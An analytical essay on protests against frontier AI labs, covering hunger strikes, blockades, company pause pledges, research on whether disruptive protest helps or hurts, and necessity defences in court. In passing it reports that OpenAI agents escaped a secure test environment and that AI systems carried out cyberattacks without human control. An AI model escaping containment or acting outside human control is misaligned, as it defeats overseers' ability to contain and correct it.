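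Michaël Trazzi allowed for this objection from the start of his 2025 hunger strike outside Google DeepMind by asking Demis Hassabis to promise a halt conditional on the company's rivals halting too. His open letter, quoted by Dazed, named the major companies "in the West and China", so DeepMind would have to stop only when no major rival was left to replace it. According to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development*, Trazzi hoped that if enough leaders made the promise publicly, "you get global coordination around a pause".

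But one such promise does nothing by itself. Suppose four American companies are each 50% likely to make it, independently of one another. The chance that all four do is one in 16, and securing the first promise doubles it to one in eight. If four Chinese companies must also agree, and each is only 10% likely to, the first promise still doubles the chance of a worldwide halt, but only from one in 160,000 to one in 80,000. Trazzi can reply that the chances are not independent, because each promise makes the next one easier to give. That is plausible, and it is the main thing such a campaign needs to show.

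Companies would also have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Otherwise the most trusting company would halt alone.

A conditional demand therefore answers the replaceability objection while still aiming for a halt, but it is unlikely to succeed. It also suits a hunger strike better than a blockade, because the protesters need a statement from the company and don't need to keep anyone out of a building. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, which introduces a documentary about the fast, Trazzi says the fast won support from DeepMind employees, but he gives no sign that it changed the company's plans.

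### Where the companies stand

Anthropic used to promise to pause whether or not its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's safety policy committed it to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explains that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

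The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and rests openly on replaceability. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now makes commitments that depend on its rivals. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or have dramatically accelerated AI progress:

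| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A close race in which some competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

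The first promise follows the lead-and-delay model almost exactly, because Anthropic will wait only as long as its lead lasts. The promise would not apply in the rough tie of November 2026. The protesters most fear the situation in the last row, where the company has left itself free to decide what to do.

Company leaders have since moved towards slowing down together. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing" the frontier, meaning taking enough time to make models safe without halting training or technical progress. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hassabis had all publicly agreed within nine hours. Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limiting the rate of progress would require the companies to coordinate, and he wanted the government's help with that because of antitrust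 law.

The chatbot subscribers' antitrust suit followed six days later. The four plaintiffs argue that an agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI to slow down is illegal because customers would get less for their money. According to Huamani, they do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. If the plaintiffs are right, each company may slow down only on its own, without an agreement to stop its rivals from overtaking it. A judge might see an exchange of conditional promises like the one Trazzi wanted as such an agreement. A law would avoid this problem, which gives protesters a further reason to target governments.

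Even so, companies have sometimes paused on their own. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and that this period could grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

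These pauses suggest that a laboratory can lose some weeks without giving up the race. Six working weeks of 40 hours come to 240 hours, so protesters would need 96 afternoon blockades of two and a half hours each to delay Anthropic directly by as much, even if each one stopped all work. Amodei gave no sign that protest had influenced the decision. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

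### Choosing the most willing company

Anthropic talks about the danger more than its competitors do, and it has attracted the largest blockade and two long hunger strikes. Targeting it may be good tactics, because a company that already accepts most of the protesters' premises is the most likely to concede something, and its concession may spread. Amodei says he asks people who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a product warning or a conditional promise from Anthropic would put pressure on its competitors.

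Blockading only the companies that admit the danger may also give executives a reason to keep quiet about it. Callender is relying on embarrassment, and told Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, that a fast of 40 days or more would be "bad press for Anthropic". But such press may send customers and recruits to a competitor that has promised less.

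Mowshowitz would be less worried about weakening Anthropic. He thinks the company's race towards superintelligence induces others to race too, and that even its safety standards are "woefully inadequate". On that view, its good reputation is part of the problem because it makes the race look responsible.

The best target depends on what the protesters want. If they want a promise or a warning, it makes sense to begin with the company most likely to agree and then move on to the next, as Callender says he will. If they want a delay, Anthropic was a poor choice in November 2026, because OpenAI was equally advanced and could have carried on. Protesters can reduce the penalty for candour by treating every laboratory alike, as the marchers did in July when they visited three in one afternoon.

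## Whether disruption helps or harms the cause

Embarrassing a company works only if the public sides with the protesters. Most other ways a blockade might lead to a law also depend on public sympathy, so protesters need to know how people react to disruption.

Much of the research concerns the radical flank effect, the effect, good or bad, that a movement's more extreme wing has on support for its moderate wing. Haines, who coined the term in 1984, studied donations to American civil rights groups. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, recounts his finding that as more radical black organisations became active in the 1960s, white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the NAACP, which is a positive effect. Among opponents of AI development, Stop AI is the radical flank, and PauseAI and ControlAI are moderate in their tactics, if not in their aims.

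Disruption might change people's minds in several ways:

- Contrast: a volunteer who writes to a senator looks more reasonable next to somebody who chains a door.
- Guilt by association: people who dislike the chained door come to distrust the letter-writer as well.
- Attention: reporters cover a blockade and ignore a petition, so more people hear about the danger.
- Bargaining pressure: people who do not share the protesters' concern give way because they want the disruption to end.

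### Support for moderate groups

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether a radical group makes a moderate one look better by contrast or worse by association. In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and aims but kept the description of the second, moderate group the same.

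In the first experiment, on animal rights, some people read that the first group held marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic, kept people out of meat companies' offices, threw blood and entrails over streets and trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. Support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 among people who had read about the radical tactics and 5.01 among the others. In the second experiment, on climate change, the radicals damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Support for the moderates, measured on a different scale, averaged 73.2 among people who had read about those tactics and 69.3 among the others.

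Both gains are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. In the first experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained.

People who had read about radical tactics also rated the moderates' tactics as less radical, which fits the contrast explanation. But Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favours contrast, because participants read about one group right after the other. The experiments also did not include a hostile politician or newspaper telling people that the two groups were the same.

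The researchers concluded that the effect comes from radical tactics rather than radical aims. When the first group's aim was moderate, its radical tactics raised support for the other group by 0.42 points in the first experiment and 5.1 in the second. When its aim was also radical, the gains were only 0.05 and 2.6. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, Stop AI may help other groups less than a disruptive group with a moderate aim would, because it combines disruptive tactics with the aim of a permanent ban.

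Other researchers have looked for the effect outside the laboratory. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) examines a week in November 2022 when the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,415 people before and after the blockades, in a survey that Social Change Lab had described in an earlier write-up. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support rose more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown.

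A United Nations climate summit overlapped with the protests and may explain much of the overall rise. It explains less well why the rise was associated with awareness of Just Stop Oil in particular. But people were not randomly assigned to hear about the blockades, and those who followed the news most closely may have differed from others in other ways.

The largest experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*, contradicts these results. The researchers published their plan in advance and tested a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The researchers found no evidence that the extreme actions increased support for a more moderate group.

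A systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025), summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radical groups usually either strengthen or weaken moderate ones. Many of the studies it covers found a positive effect, but a negative one seems more likely when the radicals use violence. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by actively distancing themselves from radicals.

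### Support for the cause

More support for Friends of the Earth does not necessarily mean more support for climate policy. In the M25 survey, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil became, if anything, slightly less supportive of climate policies, though the link was weak enough to be due to chance. There were also signs of polarisation, with awareness of Just Stop Oil tending to go with more support for climate policy among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth and less among people who did not.

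Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, found clearer harm in six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its activists blocked highways or vandalised property. In five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their prior ideology. As Stanford Graduate School of Business explains the dilemma, the tactics most likely to get the attention of people in power also lose popular support.

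In the French experiment, reading about extreme protest likewise reduced people's support for climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies, and their willingness to join the movement. Both fell further when the action was more extreme, so occupying an office presumably reduced them less than wrecking infrastructure did.

Other researchers find that people can dislike protesters without turning against their demands. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded property and sprayed it with paint. The extreme protest alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. In The Week's *Do radical protests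 turn the public away from a cause?*, the psychologist Colin Davis reports the same pattern among British, American and Polish participants for protests about racial justice, abortion and climate change. Simpson and colleagues also found no loss of support for climate policy.

Any damage that disruption does to a cause may fade. According to an account in Commons Library, public attitudes towards animals got worse after disruptive protests at the Grand National, a British horse race, but had improved six months later.

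The best evidence that disruption can help a cause comes from *Disrupting the System Constructively* (Shuman, Saguy and colleagues, 2021), a study of 3,650 people in four settings where a disadvantaged group wanted concessions from an advantaged one. Nonviolent action that broke social norms, the category that includes sit-ins and blocked roads, increased support for concessions more than lawful protest, violence or inaction did, but only among members of the advantaged group who had been resistant to change. The researchers attribute this to "constructive disruption", meaning that the protest puts pressure on people to respond while the protesters still seem to want a solution.

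Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues explain in *When Are Social Protests Effective?* why sympathisers and opponents respond differently to protest. Sympathisers already want the policy, so a movement needs to get them to join, and they join more readily if the protest is lawful and the protesters seem like them. Opponents will never join, and their easiest response is to ignore the protest. Disruption makes it harder to ignore, and opponents may make concessions if they believe the protesters will then stop.

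Even then, opponents can be too hostile to be persuaded. The review cites research finding that civil rights sit-ins helped to change policy in places where about 58% had voted for segregation, but had the least effect where support for segregation was extremely high.

### Votes and headlines in the 1960s

The opinions people give a researcher after reading a paragraph may not affect how they vote. Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) used election results to study black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Violent protests probably shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9% in 1968, which he estimates was enough to decide the election for Richard Nixon.

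Places with riots differ from places without them in many other ways, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the riots' effect. Rain keeps people off the streets but should otherwise have little effect on how they vote months later. If drier places had more violent protest and then moved towards the Republicans, the violence is a likely cause of the shift.

Wasow thinks protests influenced voters mainly through the press. He compared articles about 500 protests and found that newspapers wrote about civil rights after nonviolent protests and about riots after violent ones. The word "store", for instance, usually appeared near "riot" in articles about violent protests, but often referred to a boycott or a sit-in when the protest was nonviolent. Police violence against peaceful protesters increased coverage, and reporters still framed it as a story about rights.

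The nonviolent protests in the study included illegal sit-ins, so Wasow's results are not evidence against lawbreaking itself. The results are harder to apply to the protest at Anthropic's doorway in San Francisco, because the police only ticketed the protesters and reporters had no brutality to show. Ryan Enos, a political scientist quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns against careless comparisons even between the riots of the 1960s and modern ones, because racial politics has changed so much and the earlier riots were far more destructive.

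### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because researchers have measured different things:

| What the researchers measured | Disruption helped | Little or no effect | Disruption harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the disruptive group | None of these studies | None of these studies | Simpson and colleagues; Feinberg and colleagues; *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* |
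| Support for moderate groups | Simpson and colleagues; Ostarek and colleagues | *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | None of these studies |
| Support for the cause | Shuman and colleagues, among resistant people | Simpson and colleagues; Nylund and colleagues | Feinberg and colleagues; *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* |
| Votes | Wasow, for nonviolent protest | None of these studies | Wasow, for violent protest |

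The first row is the least controversial. Disruption makes people like activists less, so it is risky for a group that needs to grow. Stop AI hopes to recruit millions of people and will have trouble doing so with tactics that make them less willing to join.

The evidence is divided on the third row, which matters most to anyone who wants a law. Differences in tactics explain some of the division, since "radical" covers everything from sitting in a lobby to throwing stones at cars. The audience also matters, because Shuman and colleagues found a benefit only among resistant people, which an average over everyone could hide.

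Experiments also don't measure how much attention a protest gets, because everyone in them reads about it. In real life, most people never hear of a permitted march. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, found that in April 2023 British newspapers gave Just Stop Oil's small disruptive protests more coverage than they gave a London climate march hundreds of times the size of the group's largest protest.

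More attention increases a protest's effect on its cause, whether the protest helps or harms it. Suppose a march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 1% of them, which makes 1,000 new supporters. A blockade reaches a million. If it wins over 0.5% of them and puts off 0.3%, the cause gains 2,000 supporters, twice as many as from the march, even though the blockade persuades a smaller share of its audience. But if it wins over 0.3% and puts off 0.5%, the cause loses 2,000.

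### What Just Stop Oil got for its publicity

Stop AI credits Just Stop Oil with winning a halt to new oil and gas licences. Berglund and colleagues are more measured. They divide the complaint that a protest is counterproductive into four questions: whether it has turned the public against the demand, turned the public against the wider movement, made policy on the issue worse, or led the state to repress protest.

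They find in Just Stop Oil's favour on the first and third questions. It did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's net-zero emissions target. It made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue and forced politicians to take a position on them, but it did little to raise awareness of climate change, which was already very high. Its effects on support for the climate movement and on repression were less clear.

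The group could not control what reporters wrote about it. Newspaper articles that mentioned it fell most often under "civil unrest", followed by crime and legal action. Over two years, almost a third of the Daily Mail's articles about it used the term "eco-zealots". Still, in July 2023, when activists disrupted Wimbledon and other events, 427 articles on the sports pages mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157.

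### Press coverage of the AI protests

News reports on the protests outside Anthropic show a similar contrast on a much smaller scale. KQED and The San Francisco Focal both began their headlines about the November 2026 blockade with the four arrests. Katsuyama (2026) was kinder to the protesters in the local television report *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, introducing them as AI researchers and community members, which makes them sound worth hearing.

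Elliot Callender's fast conveyed the demand better. Davis's article mentions self-improving AI in its headline, explains the term and lists several of Callender's demands. A few headlines are weak evidence, but they are consistent with what Berglund and colleagues found, since a fast gives reporters no arrests to write about.

Some supporters think the blockade was too gentle. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, was encouraged that the event was well attended and drew the press after only a couple of days' planning. But he complains that some signs were inside jokes and others appealed to Anthropic's conscience, such as "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". One speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then took the microphone back to explain that this meant shutting down only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli thinks it would have looked to a reporter like "a family squabble".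 In the December article, Pho also remarks on the gap between the movement's sense of urgency and its openness to drastic measures.

The research on constructive disruption suggests that friendliness may have been an advantage. A company or legislator is more likely to concede something to protesters who seem willing to stop when they get it. Callender's published conditions show that willingness unusually well. Tadepalli worries about a different audience, members of the public who have never heard of recursive self-improvement and will judge how serious it is partly by how the protesters behave.

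### Violence at the edge of the movement

In late 2025, a Stop AI founder struck the group's new leader. San Francisco police also called him a potentially violent threat to OpenAI, which was a warning about what he might do, not a finding that he had attacked anyone there. When Wynd Kaufmyn went on trial in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen the founder since his disappearance, according to Gazetteer SF.

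Stop AI expelled him, but its members also treated him as someone in trouble. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch, saying they were worried about him and could all "learn from our past mistakes".

The episode made national news, but only Gazetteer SF came to the press conference. One member whom police consider dangerous can attract more coverage than a trial the group hoped would publicise its warnings. Anyone who first heard of Stop AI through the episode would associate it with a threat to OpenAI's staff.

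The review by Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues cites an analysis of many movements, which found that those with a violent flank were more likely to achieve their policy goals. But the review also finds that violence is consistently worse than lawful protest at bringing people into a movement, and that it may work only where the political climate already favours concessions. A movement that can gather about 100 people for a blockade needs recruits far more than the ability to frighten people.

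Violence can also lead to laws its perpetrators would hate. Wasow describes how, in the week after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, when violent protest had reached a record level, Congress added an anti-riot measure backed by conservatives to that year's Civil Rights Act.

### How far the climate evidence carries over

None of the experiments described here tested a protest against AI, and the results may well be different for one. Nearly everyone in Britain already knew about climate change when Just Stop Oil began, so it had few people left to inform. Superintelligence is less familiar, even in Congress if Connor Leahy's impression is right, so attention should help AI protesters more than it helped climate protesters. But people with no settled opinion may be easier to put off, especially if they first hear about the subject because of a blockade.

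The contrast between radicals and moderates may help the cause less in the case of AI. Social Change Lab thinks the positive flank effect may depend on a large movement in which people can easily tell the two apart. Friends of the Earth is well known in Britain, but someone who hears about a chained door in San Francisco may never have heard of PauseAI. The AI groups also make their radicals and moderates harder to distinguish. David Krueger has spoken both at parliamentary hearings and at the blockade, so an opponent could easily present the lobbyists and the blockaders as one movement.

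The AI protesters' choice of target works in their favour. Just Stop Oil held up drivers and interrupted tennis matches, whereas blocking a laboratory door inconveniences few members of the public. When Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, Social Change Lab's polling found no loss of support for climate policy, and the group suspects this was partly because the depots are remote from ordinary life. Hendrik Meyer, who studies German media coverage, told Climate Matters that blocking roads may offend Germans as deeply as violence offends people elsewhere, because the car is a "sacred cow". However, the French experiment involved an office occupation, which resembles the AI blockades more closely than a motorway protest does, and the result was still negative.

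Shuman and colleagues' finding about resistant people is the hardest to apply. Most Americans already want more regulation of AI, so the public is mainly sympathetic on that question, and lawful protest mobilises sympathetic people best. The public is more resistant to a ban, since most voters prefer safety standards. But the original studies asked an advantaged group to give something up for a disadvantaged one, and voters are not an advantaged group in relation to Stop AI. The companies are also resistant, but a two-and-a-half-hour blockade gives them little reason to bargain.

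### Backlash in the three tests

Backlash lowers a protest's chance of success and can turn its expected benefit into a loss. Given the evidence, protesters cannot assume that a blockade helps merely because it gets into the news, though they also cannot put a number on the risk that it will backfire. Under the evidence-relative standard, organisers should take the French result as seriously as the encouraging ones.

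Even a positive flank effect might not give Stop AI what it wants. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, the moderate group gained support and the radical group lost it. If protest against AI followed the same pattern, blockades would help moderate groups that ask for audits and incident reports. Someone who thinks those measures would make extinction less likely can count that as a success. To do the same, Stop AI would have to argue that audits are a step towards a ban rather than a substitute for one.

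Backlash is also a harm in itself, and much of it falls on other campaigners. Suppose a legislator cancels a briefing with ControlAI because she has just seen on television a door that protesters chained shut. ControlAI's staff have wasted the months they spent getting the meeting, and they never agreed to take that risk. PauseAI's volunteers keep to the law, but they cannot prevent voters from confusing them with Stop AI. The Austrian experiment suggests that the volunteers could protect themselves by publicly criticising the blockades. Stop AI would then lose still more support, but it should accept that loss if the blockades were meant to help the moderates.

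Repression closes lawful channels more directly. Berglund and colleagues note that several countries have introduced stricter protest laws in response to climate activism. In July 2024, a British court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to four to five years in prison. Stricter laws may also restrict people who have never taken part in disruptive protest, such as the organisers of a permitted march.

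A blockade can complicate the last-resort test by changing which alternatives remain. If legislators stop meeting campaigners after a series of blockades, lawful means become less promising, and another blockade may look more necessary. But protesters who helped bring about that refusal cannot fairly use it to excuse the earlier blockades. Before acting, they have to count the loss of those meetings among the harms of a blockade.

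## The same tests in court

A protester on trial in California can ask the judge to let the jury consider a necessity defence, which is close to the three tests. The defence excuses or justifies a crime committed to prevent a greater harm when no lawful alternative existed. Stop AI announced that two of its founders would plead necessity at a trial due in January 2025 over three blockades at OpenAI the previous autumn, because the company was "building something that could kill everyone".

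### The elements of the defence

Judges in California explain the defence to juries in the words of a standard instruction, CALCRIM 3403. The defendant must show that each of six things is more likely true than not:

| What the defendant must prove | Closest moral test |
|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else | Just cause, with imminence |
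| She had no adequate legal alternative | Last resort |
| Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided | Proportionality |
| She actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm | Chance of success, in part |
| A reasonable person would have believed so too | The evidence-relative standard |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | None of the three |

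Chance of success is not a separate element, but nobody can reasonably believe that an act is necessary to prevent a harm if it has no prospect of preventing it. The proportionality element is more lenient than the moral test. A defendant can satisfy it even if her act was nearly as dangerous as what it prevented, whereas Jeff McMahan thinks that harming bystanders must prevent substantially more harm than it causes.

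The burden of proof applies to the existence of the risk, so a protester need not show that extinction is more likely than not. Suppose a hiker breaks into a cabin because a blizzard gives her a one-in-ten chance of freezing to death. She is surely in an emergency, and she has to prove that there was a blizzard. A protester could likewise try to prove that AI poses a 10% risk. That would be harder, because weather records can establish that there was a blizzard, while experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by tens of percentage points.

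Defendants have no automatic right to put this defence to a jury. The judge first decides whether there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept it, and protesters usually lose at that stage.

### The prosecution of Wynd Kaufmyn

Guido Reichstadter invoked the necessity defence before he put a chain on OpenAI's door in February 2025, claiming a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. The San Francisco District Attorney lists four misdemeanour charges against his fellow protester Wynd Kaufmyn: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Kaufmyn and her co-defendants readily admitted obstructing the company and told reporters that they were going to trial to raise awareness.

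In November 2025 a member of the defence team served OpenAI's Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Kaufmyn's side wanted his evidence to support the necessity defence. The subpoena also suited Stop AI's hopes for publicity. In a statement quoted in Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*, the group said that, for the first time in history, "a jury of normal people" would be asked about the threat of extinction. A judge quashed the subpoena in December. At a press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn said that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would still argue necessity and that the defence team hoped to reissue the subpoena. She told Gazetteer SF that the trial would probably last ten days if the judge allowed the defence, and less if he did not.

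On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney announced Kaufmyn's conviction. The jury had found her guilty on all four counts, although Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had testified as an expert witness. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail but would serve seven, because each day served counted as two. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and either pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service instead. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that she began her term on 14 August.

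Press accounts do not make clear whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report, says the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law, which implies that jurors weighed the question. Russell's appearance also suggests this, since an AI expert could add little on whether the defendants sat in front of a door. Neither is conclusive. At a 2016 trial in Washington state, a judge heard expert witnesses for five climate activists who had blocked trains, then refused to instruct the jury on necessity. The Stranger's *Delta 5 Trial Update* (2016) reports that the jurors had to disregard all of the experts' testimony.

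It is also unclear whether Kaufmyn has appealed against her conviction. Mishaan spoke of challenging the order to stay away from OpenAI, which is narrower than appealing against the conviction.

### Why judges usually refuse

The best-known American ruling against such defences is *United States v. Schoon* (1991). About 30 people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted against American spending in El Salvador and splashed fake blood around the room. Three of them appealed against their convictions to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

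The court distinguished two kinds of civil disobedience. In the direct kind, people break the law they object to, or stop the authorities from carrying it out in a particular case. In the indirect kind, they break some other law to make their point. The Tucson protesters had no quarrel with the rules about behaviour in tax offices, so theirs was indirect. The court held that indirect civil disobedience can never meet the test of necessity, for reasons that correspond closely to the moral tests:

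- **Proportionality:** a lawful government policy does not count as a legal harm, so there is nothing to weigh against the crime.
- **Chance of success:** disrupting a tax office does not end a war. Somebody else, usually Congress, has to decide to change the policy.
- **Last resort:** Congress can change its mind at any time, so petitioning it is always a legal alternative.

The last of these is stricter than anything in Rawls, who did not require people to repeat appeals they could reasonably think fruitless. No one can satisfy it while a lawful route exists, however poor the odds, so nobody who wants a change in federal policy could ever do so.

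*Schoon* does not bind California's state courts, and AI protesters can distinguish their case from it. No Act of Congress requires OpenAI to build superintelligence, so they are not asking a jury to condemn a government policy. They can also say they were obstructing the dangerous work itself. In the same statement about the trial, Stop AI described all its actions against OpenAI as an attempt to slow the company down. But KQED reports that the offices were closed on the Saturday the group chained the door. Locking a closed office can hardly slow anyone down, so the protest had to rely mainly on publicity. Publicity prevents a catastrophe only if other people then decide to act, which was the weakness in the Tucson protesters' case.

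Washington's courts have become more generous since the 2016 trial. In *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021), the state's supreme court considered the case of George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor who had blocked a railway to protest against trains carrying coal and oil. It held that a defendant may try to show, from a history of failed attempts, that the legal alternatives were futile, and that the jury decides whether they were. An appeals court had already taken a similar view in *State v. Ward* (2019), which involved another climate activist. The judges held that Ward should have been able to argue that his act was necessary, but did not find that it was.

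Washington's rule is much closer to the moral test, because a lawful alternative counts only if it offers some real hope of success. Under that rule, Kaufmyn could have cited the companies' refusal to pause in 2023 and the veto of California's safety bill five months before her protest. She would still have had to explain why protesting on the sidewalk was not an adequate legal alternative.

If prosecutors charge the four people arrested outside Anthropic in November 2026, the defendants will have to address another alternative to the blockade, a lawsuit that had already been filed. A week before the blockade, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with OpenAI's escaped agents and later cyberattacks by AI systems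 acting without human control. A prosecutor could argue that the blockaders should have waited to see whether a judge would restrain the companies.

That argument works only if such a suit can succeed. The full title of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* gives lawyers' answer as "Not So Fast". Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property, which is easier to show if a cyberattack has already happened than if the feared harm is a future extinction. If the court dismisses the suit on grounds like this, later protesters will have better evidence that they can't rely on litigation.

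Juries have often been more lenient with protesters than judges have. Brownlee (2023), in *Expert Report*, mentions an English jury that in 2008 acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had done about £30,000 of damage to a power station. By 1976 three Montreal juries had acquitted Henry Morgentaler, a doctor who performed abortions in defiance of Canada's criminal code. Defendants therefore have good reason to want a jury to hear a necessity defence, even when a judge thinks it has no basis in law. Brownlee also cites legal scholarship suggesting that judges are ambivalent about the defence in general, not just in protest cases.

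### A defence based on conviction

Brownlee, a philosopher, wrote her report for the defence of two climate activists in the Canadian case *R. v. Breen*. She examines two explanations of why necessity should excuse or justify a crime. The first is that the defendant did less harm than she prevented. Brownlee finds this too crude when people's lives and rights are at stake, and would ask instead whether the defendant committed a lesser injustice to avoid a greater one. The second is that the crisis overpowered the defendant's will, so she is not to blame. This fits someone who panics, but Brownlee thinks it makes someone like Rosa Parks look weak when she was being brave.

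Brownlee therefore outlines a separate defence based on the demands of moral conviction. It would be an excuse, so a court could accept it without deciding that the protest was right. The former UK law commissioner Jeremy Horder would excuse some conscientious objectors. She argues that the excuse fits nonviolent civil disobedience even better, because people who break the law openly and accept the risks show how sincere they are.

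Kaufmyn would be a good candidate. She sat in full view, waited for the police and did not deny what she had done. According to ynet, she had been protesting for decades, including against nuclear weapons. Her lawyer would have needed to prove only that her belief was deep and genuine, not anything about superintelligence.

But the anti-abortion activists who chained themselves together inside a Washington clinic could be just as sincere. A court that excused Kaufmyn on this ground would have to consider excusing them too. Brownlee can accept that, because excusing an act does not endorse it. For the same reason, the conviction defence has no bearing on the three tests. A receptionist loses the same afternoon whether or not the person blocking her way is sincere. The Canadian court accepted as evidence only parts of the report's early pages, which describe the history and purpose of civil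 disobedience.

### What a failed defence shows about the ethics

Kaufmyn's supporters thought the verdict was wrong. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, Holdo (2026) reports that many people felt she had done what all citizens should be doing. He quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who found it farcical that she went to jail while chief executives who warn of extinction did not.

An act can be both illegal and right, as Rosa Parks's was. One reason a court might reject a justified protest is that judges have to make rules for everybody. A driver who runs a red light at three in the morning, with no other car for miles, may do nothing wrong. But a court cannot acquit every driver who says the road was empty, because it could not tell which of them were careful.

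The other reason is that a criminal trial is a bad place to settle policy. A jury cannot work out the probability of a catastrophe in a ten-day trial when specialists have disagreed about it for a decade. Judges are wary of the subject even in civil cases. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI limited Russell's testimony to risks that she found credible. Extinction was less relevant there, because Musk's complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, but a judge who expected jurors to weigh such testimony easily would have had less reason to exclude it.

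One can reply that the courts' reasons are also good moral reasons. Brownlee notes that some judges treat civil disobedience as worse than ordinary crime because protesters claim a freedom to ignore laws that others bind themselves to follow. That complaint is about fairness, and it would be reasonable even if no court existed. Leaving policy to Congress also respects the other citizens who elected it. And if drivers often misjudge whether a road is empty, each driver has a reason to distrust her own judgement at the red light, whether or not the police are watching.

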